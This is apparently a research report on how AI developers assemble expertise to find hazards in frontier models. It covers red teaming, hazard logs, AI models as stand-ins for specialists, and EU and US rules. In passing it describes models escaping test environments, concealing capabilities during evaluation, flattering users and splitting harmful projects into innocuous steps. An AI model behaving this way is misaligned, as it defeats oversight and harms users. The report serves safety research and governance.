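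Many exercises that look open-ended only search for categories of harm set in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer little credit for red teaming by human experts because the experts looked for the preset categories of "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs". The raters also wanted the developer to specify how much expertise its red teamers needed and why its own staff had enough.

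A company could run the exercise in four steps. First, it pairs people from different fields and gives them the model, the tools its users will have, and time to explore without an assigned subject. Second, the pairs record anything that surprises them, even if they can't yet connect it to a harm. Third, a small group sorts the records and investigates the most promising ones. Campos and colleagues suggest doing this in several rounds, each more thorough than the last. They suggest starting with fishbone diagrams, which work backwards from an event to its possible causes. Fourth, the company enters any serious hazard in the hazard log, assigns it an owner, and has someone build a pathway model for it.

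Campos and colleagues propose doing most risk management while planning a model, before commercial pressure to release it builds up. Open-ended red teaming can't start until there is a model to explore, so deadlines can cut it short. A company could protect this work by committing, before training starts, to spend a set number of hours on it.

### A table of field combinations

The fourth method is to list every combination of fields. Four fields form 6 pairs, 4 groups of three and 1 group of four, which makes 11 combinations, and each field belongs to 7 of them. If the team met for 90 minutes on each combination, the meetings would take 16.5 hours. If one specialist represented a field at every meeting that involved it, she would attend for 10.5 hours.

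For each combination, the specialists could adapt Wisakanto and colleagues' three questions about pairs of features and ask whether something from one field could open a route to harm in another, make a known harm worse, or turn it into a different kind of harm. They record each hazard they find, as in the three entries below. These entries are illustrative and don't come from any company's log. A real log would give people's names as well as their jobs.

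| Fields | Hazard | Owner | Question | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and social science | Someone uses the model to win the trust of employees who check orders for dangerous material | Head of biosecurity | Do trained employees skip more checks when the model has written the messages? | 1 March 2027, or when a new model does much better on persuasion tests |
| Cybersecurity and machine learning | A model reaches real computer systems during a test | Head of test infrastructure | Who confirms that the environment is closed, and can that person stop the test? | 15 January 2027, or before a new supplier provides an environment |
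| All four | A model splits a harmful project into steps that each look ordinary | Head of misuse investigations | Can anyone recognise the whole project from the records the company keeps? | 1 February 2027, or when a model can work alone for twice as long |

Each review has a date and an event that would bring it forward. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that reviewing risk models only on fixed dates is not enough. A company that reviews its risk models every January could miss a major change in February, then recheck entries the following January that nothing had affected.

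It is usually better to assign a hazard to the person who controls whatever would stop it, because the person who knows most about it often can't do much about it. For example, a machine-learning researcher may best understand why a model would look for a way out of a test environment, but the head of test infrastructure can close the environment.

The team should also record the combinations in which it found no hazards, with the date and the names of the people who looked. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an empty row means that specialists searched carefully or that nobody looked.

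### The integrator

Someone has to look after the whole log. Campos and colleagues borrow a division of work from other industries, in which designated senior managers own particular risks and make the decisions about them. A Chief Risk Officer is responsible for the process, advises the managers and challenges their decisions, but owns no risk. An integrator on a hazard team could similarly own the hazard log without owning any of the hazards in it.

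The separation matters because an integrator who owned hazards would be checking her own work. She would also tend to take on every hazard that nobody else wanted, and end up with far more than she had time for.

The integrator's main job is to compare entries in the risk log. Campos and colleagues suggest a log that records each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the measurements that would reveal a change, the state of the safeguards, and a plan of action. For hazards that involve more than one field, the log should also list every assumption that one field makes about another and who confirmed it. In the earlier example of a model working on long tasks, an integrator would have seen that the biologist was relying on a supervisor who, according to the social scientist, had stopped reading.

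The integrator needs enough interactional expertise in each field to notice when two specialists contradict each other. People at Jackson and colleagues' workshop observed that deep knowledge of a subject and a broader understanding of how AI changes the situation often belong to different people. The integrator mostly contributes the broader understanding.

She also needs some rules to enforce. The following would deal with the failures described so far, though nobody appears to have tested them as a set:

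- Every hazard has one owner, though other people can help.
- The owner can order a test and delay a release, or can reach someone who can do so the same day.
- The owner can't close an entry until a specialist from each field involved has agreed or has put an objection in writing.
- If a hazard has no owner after two weeks, it belongs to the executive who approves releases. That person can assign it to someone else, and now has a reason to.
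- When an owner leaves, the hazard passes to that person's manager until someone else accepts it.

Under these rules, the three teams that each expected another to handle imitated voices would have had two weeks to find out that none of them was doing so.

### Objections and replies

#### The combinations multiply

The number of combinations stays at a manageable eleven only because "biology" counts as one field. For *n* fields, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations. If the team treated virology, bacteriology, toxicology and other specialties as separate fields and reached ten fields in total, there would be 1,013 combinations, and spending 90 minutes on each would take about 1,520 hours. Risk models have a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs to consider, while one with ten parameters has 45.

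Wisakanto and colleagues examine pairs systematically, but they don't try to cover every larger group. They take the larger groups from a catalogue of known or imagined threats. Examining the 45 pairs among ten specialties would take 67.5 hours, which a large AI company could spare.

Looking only at pairs can miss hazards that depend on three or more factors. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a model with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Together, these could allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would. A team looking at pairs might still catch some of these hazards by asking, for each pair, what else would have to be true for it to become dangerous.

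#### The owner may lack authority or knowledge

Mylius's delayed shutdown is an example of this problem, because the security staff knew what to do but couldn't insist on it. Making senior managers responsible for hazards, as Campos and colleagues propose, helps because they have more authority. But they also have products to release, and they may know less about the hazard than anyone else involved. OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users after someone with the authority to stop it had heard the testers' doubts.

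Authority matters more than knowledge, because an owner can consult specialists but needs the power to delay a release. The rule about written objections is meant to ensure that the owner hears what the specialists know, but it can't make a manager give the specialists' objections enough weight. For that reason, Campos and colleagues also want oversight by the company's board, and auditors who don't report to the managers whose decisions they examine.

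#### Structure can narrow attention

People given a table tend to concentrate on filling it in, so a team could complete all 11 rows, give every hazard an owner and be less alert to hazards than before. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. Wisakanto and colleagues see a similar danger in safety cases, whose writers may define the setting so narrowly that awkward risks are left out.

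Mylius still thinks a systematic search is worthwhile, but he recommends keeping it focused on action. He takes this lesson from the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan.

Both sides have a point, and a team can combine their approaches. Specialists can list hazards privately before they see any table, and the team can keep some hours for open-ended red teaming afterwards. The log should record how each hazard was first found. If red teamers keep finding serious hazards that don't fit in the table, the team has divided up the fields badly and should change the table.

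### Use on real frontier models

Red teaming has been used on real models far more than any other method. Campos and colleagues consider OpenAI's published account of its work on GPT-4o a good foundation for a systematic search. But much red teaming stays within known categories, so the large number of exercises is little evidence of how well open-ended red teaming works.

SaferAI's cyber models also use real AI models' scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. The cyber models estimate the size of hazards that somebody has already chosen to study. Nobody can yet check the estimates for catastrophes against events, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned their method into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, which should make the method easier to try.

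Mylius had only the sketch to work from for STPA, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The most encouraging evidence he cites is from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, these were ordinary software services, and their engineers could look up what each part was supposed to do.

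Mylius also outlines a trial that an AI company could run. One or two people would learn STPA, which he thinks would take a few weeks for someone already working in system safety. They would choose one threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare the hazards they found with those already on the company's list, while tracking the cost. The trial would be more informative if a second group spent the same number of hours on the same system in an ordinary expert workshop. Otherwise, any new hazards might be the result of a second look at the system rather than of STPA.

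## Can AI systems stand in for specialists the team lacks?

If a team has no toxicologist, an AI model can help it think of toxicological hazards, but the team still needs someone who can tell which suggestions are right. In the studies so far, models have been better at proposing hazards than at judging them. Most of the evidence concerns cars, chemical processes and other engineered systems, so it applies only indirectly to hazards of frontier AI models.

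### Why ask a model?

A model has learned from text in all of these fields, while a specialist usually knows only one well. In the earlier hospital-assistant example, a toxicologist, an intrusion specialist and a human-factors researcher each knew one fact about how an outsider could cause a fatal dose. Experts have written about all three kinds of problem, so a model might connect the facts even if nobody in the meeting did. It is also available at any hour and costs very little to use.

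In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sort risks by whether a project's safety analysts know about them and whether language models do. They expect models to help most with well-documented risks that the analysts have overlooked, and least with risks that are barely documented because they are too new or too specific to one system. A hazard that spans several fields can fall partly into both groups, because textbooks may cover each step even if nobody has written about the combination.

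Even a wrong answer from a model can be useful. Diemert and Weber (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* that it may reveal an assumption the team forgot to state. If a model's answer assumes that doctors read the original records, the team may realise that it never checked whether they do.

Some tools already stand in for specialists when teams assess AI products. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, which generates examples of how a product's failures could affect different groups of people, and Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents relevant to what a developer is building. A team with no social scientist could use them to identify affected people it had overlooked. However, past incidents are a poor guide to kinds of harm that haven't happened before.

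### Models that carried out hazard analyses

Diemert and Weber questioned ChatGPT about a water heater, and Qi and colleagues had it analyse an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. Both teams used STPA, a method for finding unsafe instructions. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same piping diagram. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on the hazard of cars accelerating when they shouldn't.

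| Study | Human comparison | What the models did well | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | None, but the two researchers marked the answers | 50 of 78 answers contained something correct and useful | 46 of 78 contained a mistake |
| Qi and colleagues | Experts' published analyses | Working step by step, ChatGPT found every unsafe instruction the experts had, and more | Asked for the whole analysis at once, it missed some |
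| Lee and colleagues | An expert's worksheet | Worksheets closely resembled the expert's (similarity scores above 86%) | Only 19 to 37% of scenarios were valid |
| Wu and colleagues | Safety engineers' records of real projects | Models usually identified the people at risk | The best accuracy for the required safety level was 53% |

As Diemert and Weber added valves and a heat exchanger to the water heater, the share of ChatGPT's words that were correct and useful fell from 49 to 28 per cent, while the share that were wrong rose from 11 to 36 per cent. A hospital or an AI company is far more complicated than a water heater, but today's models are also far better than the one they used.

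Qi and colleagues got their best results when experts reviewed each answer and asked a follow-up question. The comparison favored ChatGPT, because the experts behind the published analyses had no second attempt, and ChatGPT may have seen those analyses in training. Single requests to list hazards tend to give inconsistent results, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*.

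Models have had particular trouble thinking about a system as a whole. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), slides from a workshop at MIT, ChatGPT kept naming failures of a satellite's parts when the analyst wanted dangerous states of the whole satellite. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini still failed to use systems thinking when they worked alone, and did not build on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness for finding hazards between fields, because most of those hazards come from interactions. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, but they were testing their own software on models of systems that engineers had already built.

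Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent models. Each of their 3,000 cases describes a road, the weather, the speeds and the other road users. A model had to write what could happen, then rate how often the situation arises, how bad the injuries could be and how easily people could avoid them. A table in the car industry's standard converts these ratings into a required safety level.

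The models wrote plausible accounts, but their scores for following the right chain of events in the right setting were never above 0.20 out of 1. In one case, a model described a straight road where the engineers had described a hill. Part of the low score may be unfair, because the published summary of that case doesn't mention a hill among the facts given to the model. But the model also left out the distance to the car in front, which the summary does include.

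The models' ratings were worse than their descriptions. A simple program with a few fixed rules beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at assigning safety levels. When asked to explain their reasoning first, the models wrongly decided that 41 per cent of the cases needing a special safety level did not need one, compared with 15 per cent when they were not asked. A team without a specialist might well ask for this reasoning and feel reassured by it.

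The same split appears in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part or step could fail. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that language models can suggest new failures but rate them inconsistently. Laboratory safety is closer to a biosecurity team's work. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, and found them far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

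### Automated red teaming and research ideas

In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks on another, and a program or a third model judges which attacks worked. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used this approach to find tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot. No group of people could have written so many attacks in the same time. But the researchers needed a program to recognise offensive replies, so they were finding more examples of a harm somebody had already defined.

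Judging a model's replies is harder to automate when recognising the harm takes expertise. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop where every team had at least one doctor and one technical specialist. The teams wrote the kinds of requests they might make at work and avoided hostile ones. A model could write thousands more such requests, but someone or something with a doctor's knowledge would have to notice a dangerous dose in a fluent reply.

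AI agents have done very well at reducing known problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The researchers had only one attempt at each method, so the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage.

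This impressive result is more relevant to fixing hazards than to finding them. Somebody had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them, so the agents could use a score to check whether an idea had worked. A hazard team looking for harms that nobody has described has no such score for its ideas.

Ideas that look good can disappoint when there is no quick way to test them. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When 43 researchers later carried out ideas of both kinds, ratings fell significantly further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated safety research could look compelling yet contain errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. The paper does not test this experimentally,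 but the concern applies to a hazard list at least as much as to a research result.

### Objections to AI stand-ins

#### Models may all miss the same hazards

Suppose a team consults four models, each with a 60 per cent chance of identifying a particular hazard. If they miss hazards independently, the chance that all four miss this one is under 3 per cent (0.4⁴). If they were trained on the same texts and always miss the same hazards, that chance is 40 per cent, and the team gains nothing by using more than one.

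None of the hazard studies described here tested which of these is closer to the truth. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran their STPA software with models from five developers and got between 45 and 183 unsafe instructions per system. These totals can't show whether all five models missed the same hazard.

#### A team without a specialist may believe a bad suggestion

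The parts of this objection that researchers have tested hold up well. Lee and colleagues' worksheets looked much like an expert's, although most of the scenarios in them were invalid. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) examined the AI-written engineering documents that an automatic measure rated closest to an expert's, and still found three recurring types of failure. A team that judged such work by its appearance would accept too much of it.

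*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. A team with no toxicologist would have difficulty judging whether a toxicology question is beyond a model's abilities.

Specialists can be fooled too. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a test in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately misleading cyber threat reports as genuine as often as they accepted real ones. The result is weak because only ten people took part, but the survey found no other directly relevant evidence on whether human review works in that field.

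#### The adviser may be the model under study

An AI company may prefer to consult its own newest model because that model is often its most capable and using it doesn't require sending secrets to a competitor. But if the model has a dangerous ability that it doesn't reveal in tests, it may not reveal that ability when giving advice either. It could also overlook a weakness it isn't trying to hide.

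The studies did not test whether AI systems can stand in for missing specialists. Tetteh and colleagues came closest by having their software analyse its own design. A pair of Claude models raised 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers were looking for, while a weaker pair raised 15. No human experts did the same analysis. The results suggest capable models can recognise hazards in AI tools, but no model in the experiment had a reason to conceal one. Consulting another developer's model would reduce the conflict of interest, though both models might still miss the same hazard.

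#### Much practical knowledge is unwritten

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists on practical questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, but models in the laboratory trial often gave beginners wrong DNA sequences.

Siddique argues that operational experience and judgement come from making predictions and seeing how they turn out, and that giving a model more documents won't supply them. Wu and colleagues' results fit this argument. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a person was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid an accident, but the model put the situation in the hardest-to-control category.

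Some facts have not been written down because nobody has looked for them. For example, a researcher has to watch the doctors in a particular hospital, or check the computer logs, to find out whether they still open the original records.

### How to divide the work

Models should propose hazards for specialists to judge, but the specialists should write their own lists before they see the model's. Siddique describes four ways reading an AI draft first can narrow a search. Analysts keep to the draft's categories, spend their time checking it, and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention, and managers who saw how quickly it appeared give them less time.

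Suppose a specialist working alone would find 60 per cent of the hazards and a model 50 per cent, and that they miss hazards independently. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the specialist reads the model's draft first and each of the four effects cuts her contribution by a quarter, she finds 19 per cent (0.6 × 0.75⁴), and together they find just under 60 per cent, slightly less than she would have found alone.

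Nobody has measured the sizes of these effects in hazard analysis, where they may be smaller. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. This is another reason to use models for suggestions and leave the decisions to people.

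Some specialists already use models to suggest possible hazards. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers each used four models to look for new ways a radiotherapy planning system could fail.

Models could also make it practical to search all 1,013 combinations of ten specialties, which would take far too long in meetings. If a model proposed one hazard for each combination and a specialist spent ten minutes judging it, the judging would take about 170 hours. At the rates Lee and colleagues found, between 640 and 820 of the proposals would be invalid, so the team would need people who could reject them quickly.

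A team that lacks a specialist can use a model's suggestions to decide whom to hire and what to ask. For example, if a model suggests that a slightly altered dose of certain drugs could kill, the team has good reason to pay a toxicologist for an afternoon. The team should keep the hazard open in its log until the toxicologist has answered, with a note that only a model has assessed it. If the model finds no toxicological hazards, the team should still record that no toxicologist has checked for them.

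## What do laws and standards require of the team?

Few rules on frontier AI specify who should look for hazards. Most cover the people who test a model or audit its developer, who usually start work after someone else has listed the hazards. The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements on expertise, but some older engineering standards are clearer about who should take part in the search for hazards.

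### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to very capable models. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the Code's rules on safety and security.

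Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers, including the power to demand information and access and to have a model recalled, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that ignored the Code's rules on evaluators would not have broken the law for that reason alone.

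#### Identifying risks

Every signatory must consider four specified risks: CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation. It must also compile its own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It bases this list on general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then decides which risks on the list are systemic and writes scenarios for how each could happen.

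The company's own list could cover hazards outside the four categories. The company has to draw on examples that include public mental health, discrimination and concentration of power. A company following the Code therefore has to consider the mental health risk from a model that flatters distressed users, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. The company could still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

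The Code doesn't specify who should compile the list. It suggests gathering information through expert panels and interviews, but also through web searches and literature reviews, so a company could apparently follow the process without a virologist or a clinician. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing a risk already on the list. Testers may come across an unrelated hazard, though they aren't looking for one.

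#### Qualified evaluation teams

The requirements on expertise are much stricter once a company has identified a risk. The team that evaluates a model for that risk must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues give one list of indicative qualifications for both. They would count a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience, if relevant to the risk. They would also count having designed an evaluation method for the risk, if it is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used, or having worked for three years in a directly relevant field. If the field is too new for that, they would accept equivalent experience in a related one.

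This sensible rule should lead to teams that include both a virologist and a machine-learning researcher. However, because all CBRN threats count as one risk, a team whose only biologist was a virologist might satisfy the wording while knowing very little about bacteria, toxins or nerve agents.

The Code also combines fields within each risk but not between risks. In the earlier example of a model that wins the trust of employees who check orders for dangerous material, the CBRN team would test the model's biological capabilities and the manipulation team would test its persuasiveness. Both teams could be fully qualified and never meet. The Code mentions that one systemic risk can trigger another, which might prompt somebody to consider the combination, but no rule requires the two teams to consider it together.

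#### Independent external evaluators

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, good information security and, if they will see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must explain to the AI Office how the evaluators it chose meet the qualification criteria.

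A company can go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is realistic because few organisations can test for biological risks, and those few may well be busy when the call comes out.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a particular risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no known change that would materially increase the risk. The company must also not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for harm. This last condition depends on how well the company's own staff have searched. If they have overlooked a new route to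 harm, the company can skip the outsiders who might have noticed it.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same "similarly safe" exemption applies. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. This limit is much better for evaluators than the terms under which OpenAI has reviewed and approved its assessors' publications.

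#### Owners

The Code requires companies to define, at every level of the company, who is responsible for systemic risks. One accepted arrangement resembles the one Campos and colleagues propose. Under this arrangement, executives such as the head of research or the head of product are responsible for the risks their work creates, and they delegate parts of that responsibility to managers below them. A separate executive monitors the process and can't also run research or product development.

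Because responsibility for risks is divided by product and research area, the head of product could still be responsible for a hazard that falls between biology and persuasion. But the Code requires this only for systemic risks. If a company decides that slow harm to a few thousand users isn't a systemic risk, the Code doesn't require anyone to be responsible for it.

### NIST and the engineering standards

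NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. It recommends that a team with varied disciplines, experience and backgrounds inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. It also recommends that organisations involve people from several disciplines when working out how and where people will use a system, record who took part and prioritise collaboration among them. Finally, it recommends having staff and procedures for tracking unanticipated risks.

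The framework doesn't name the professions a frontier AI company needs or set a level of experience, so a company could assemble engineers, lawyers and designers and reasonably call the team interdisciplinary. The advice to record who took part is useful because later readers can see who was missing.

IEC 61882 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to HAZOP, the guideword method used in chemical plants. Under the guide, a leader runs the study and a recorder writes down the results. A designer explains how the system should work, a user explains how people operate it, and specialists add any other knowledge the study needs. The 2001 edition advised having at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly.

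IEC 31010 covers risk assessment techniques more generally. Its 2009 edition noted that an assessment may need several disciplines because risks can have varied causes and consequences. It recommended that a HAZOP team include people who had no direct part in the design, and that a record be kept of who was responsible for each action. The IEC has since revised both standards.

These standards come closest to describing a good hazard team, but the team size they recommend suits a section of a chemical plant better than a frontier model. A team with ten specialists, a leader, a recorder, a designer and a user would have 14 members, twice the usual maximum. An AI company would have to bring in the specialists for different sessions, and the leader would have to relay what they said from one session to the next.

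### US state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, as opposed to an audit requirement. Neither law sets qualifications for the third parties.

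Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year under SB 315, starting in January 2028 at the earliest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

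The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which Latham & Watkins reports includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm with several machine-learning researchers and no biologist could meet this requirement. It might check well whether a developer had followed its own procedures, but it would be poorly placed to notice a biological hazard that those procedures omitted.

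The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Gradual harm to a chatbot's users would probably not meet that definition.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor approved two more laws, both about the assessors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for the state to designate expert assessors as "independent verification organizations". The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has people with "sufficient technical expertise", but the law doesn't name any fields. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing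 AI companies, while inviting biologists and social scientists is optional.

An early version of SB 813 was more specific and would have required applicants to explain how they would deal with cybersecurity, CBRN threats, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Without that list, the agency can adapt more easily to new hazards, but it could also designate an organisation that knows about only one of the hazards the list named.

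The other law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Its text, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to assign people who "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. This is the clearest statement in these state laws that expertise can belong to a team. Auditors must also report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, along with important gaps in their evidence or access. But they don't have to mention manipulation if it is outside the scope. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rule on expertise by following their own profession's standards, which also require competence.

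### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Knowledge of each risk? | Fields combined? | Owner for hazards outside the listed categories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for evaluators, but not for whoever compiles the list | Technical skill with knowledge of one risk, but not across risks | Only if the company identifies the hazard as a systemic risk |
| NIST framework | No, only broad expertise | Yes, in general terms | Partly, through staff who track unanticipated risks |
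| IEC 61882 and IEC 31010 | Whatever the study needs | Yes | No fixed categories, and a named person for each action |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, only frontier model safety in general | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Depends on criteria due by 2028 | Depends on the same criteria | No |
| California AB 1405 | Whatever the audit's subject requires | Only as far as the audit requires | No |

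The measures in the first three rows are voluntary, as is SB 813. AB 1405 is the only binding rule that might require an assessor to combine expertise from different fields, and it applies to compliance audits, not searches for hazards.

### Do credentials identify people who can find hazards?

There are good reasons to doubt that the Code's benchmark of three years' relevant work is enough to identify the right experts. Virologists, many of whom would presumably meet it, scored poorly on practical questions in their own specialties and badly misjudged how beginners would do in a laboratory. Credentials also reflect established fields, but identifying a hazard that falls between two fields may require someone who has spent time in both without becoming eminent in either.

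Searches found no published critique that makes this case directly against the Code or the state laws. Public debate has mostly been about whether anyone can define a competent auditor. When the Illinois bill was in committee, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the audits, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added rules on who could be an auditor, but the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. California's Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal.

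Curran's neighbour is also the best argument for credentials. A regulator can confirm in an afternoon that an evaluator has a doctorate and three years' experience in virology. Finding out whether she is good at imagining how things go wrong would take far longer, and a company could dispute the answer. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. The comparison is weaker for hazard identification, because an accountant can check a company's figures against its records, but nobody has a complete list of a model's hazards to check an evaluator's findings against.

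Credentials are therefore a reasonable minimum, but regulators shouldn't check only those. They could also ask for the names and fields of the people who compiled the list of risks, and which subjects none of them knew well. The EU could make the biggest improvement with a small amendment that extends the Code's rule on qualified evaluation teams to the people who decide what those teams evaluate.

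## How can anyone tell whether the team's coverage is sufficient?

No complete list of an AI model's hazards exists, so a team can't count how many it has missed. But it can compare its log with another team's, with deliberately planted hazards, with published lists of risks, and with what has gone wrong in practice. Researchers have tried some of these comparisons in hospitals, and their results suggest that a single careful search misses many hazards.

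### Different teams produce different lists

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the work of two hospital teams in the same English NHS trust that had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both teams included several professions and used failure mode and effects analysis, a method for identifying how each step in a process could fail. They divided the work into the same five main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have tackled different ones first. Differences between the hospitals may explain part of the disagreement, though the teams described the process in much the same way.

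*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two such methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups with different members, each made up of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, held separate workshops. One group listed 61 risks in two hours using the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask what would happen if a step went wrong. The other listed 72 in six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA.

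Only 28 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks had even a partial match on the FMEA group's list. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list. The groups differed in members, method and time, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed to the mismatch. Nine of the ten participants believed their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so a team's own confidence is a poor guide to its coverage.

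Searches found no study in which two teams separately listed an AI model's hazards and compared the results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes how researchers could use STPA to make such a comparison for software that adjusts itself, but does not run the experiment. It warns that analysts may draw different diagrams of who controls what, which affects everything they find afterwards.

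Tetteh and colleagues repeated their AI-written analyses. In 11 of 12 combinations of model developer and system, the number of unsafe instructions varied by no more than about 12 per cent between runs. But three runs of the same model are not equivalent to analyses by three people. In one analysis, their software also linked all 156 unsafe instructions to a hazard, but it does this by design, so the links are no evidence that the resulting log is complete.

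The results of red teaming probably also depend on who does it. *STAR* (2024) warns that red teamers given a free choice may focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, so paying for more attacks may only reveal more weaknesses of the same kinds.

### Estimating the hazards nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also be applied to hazard lists. If two independent teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

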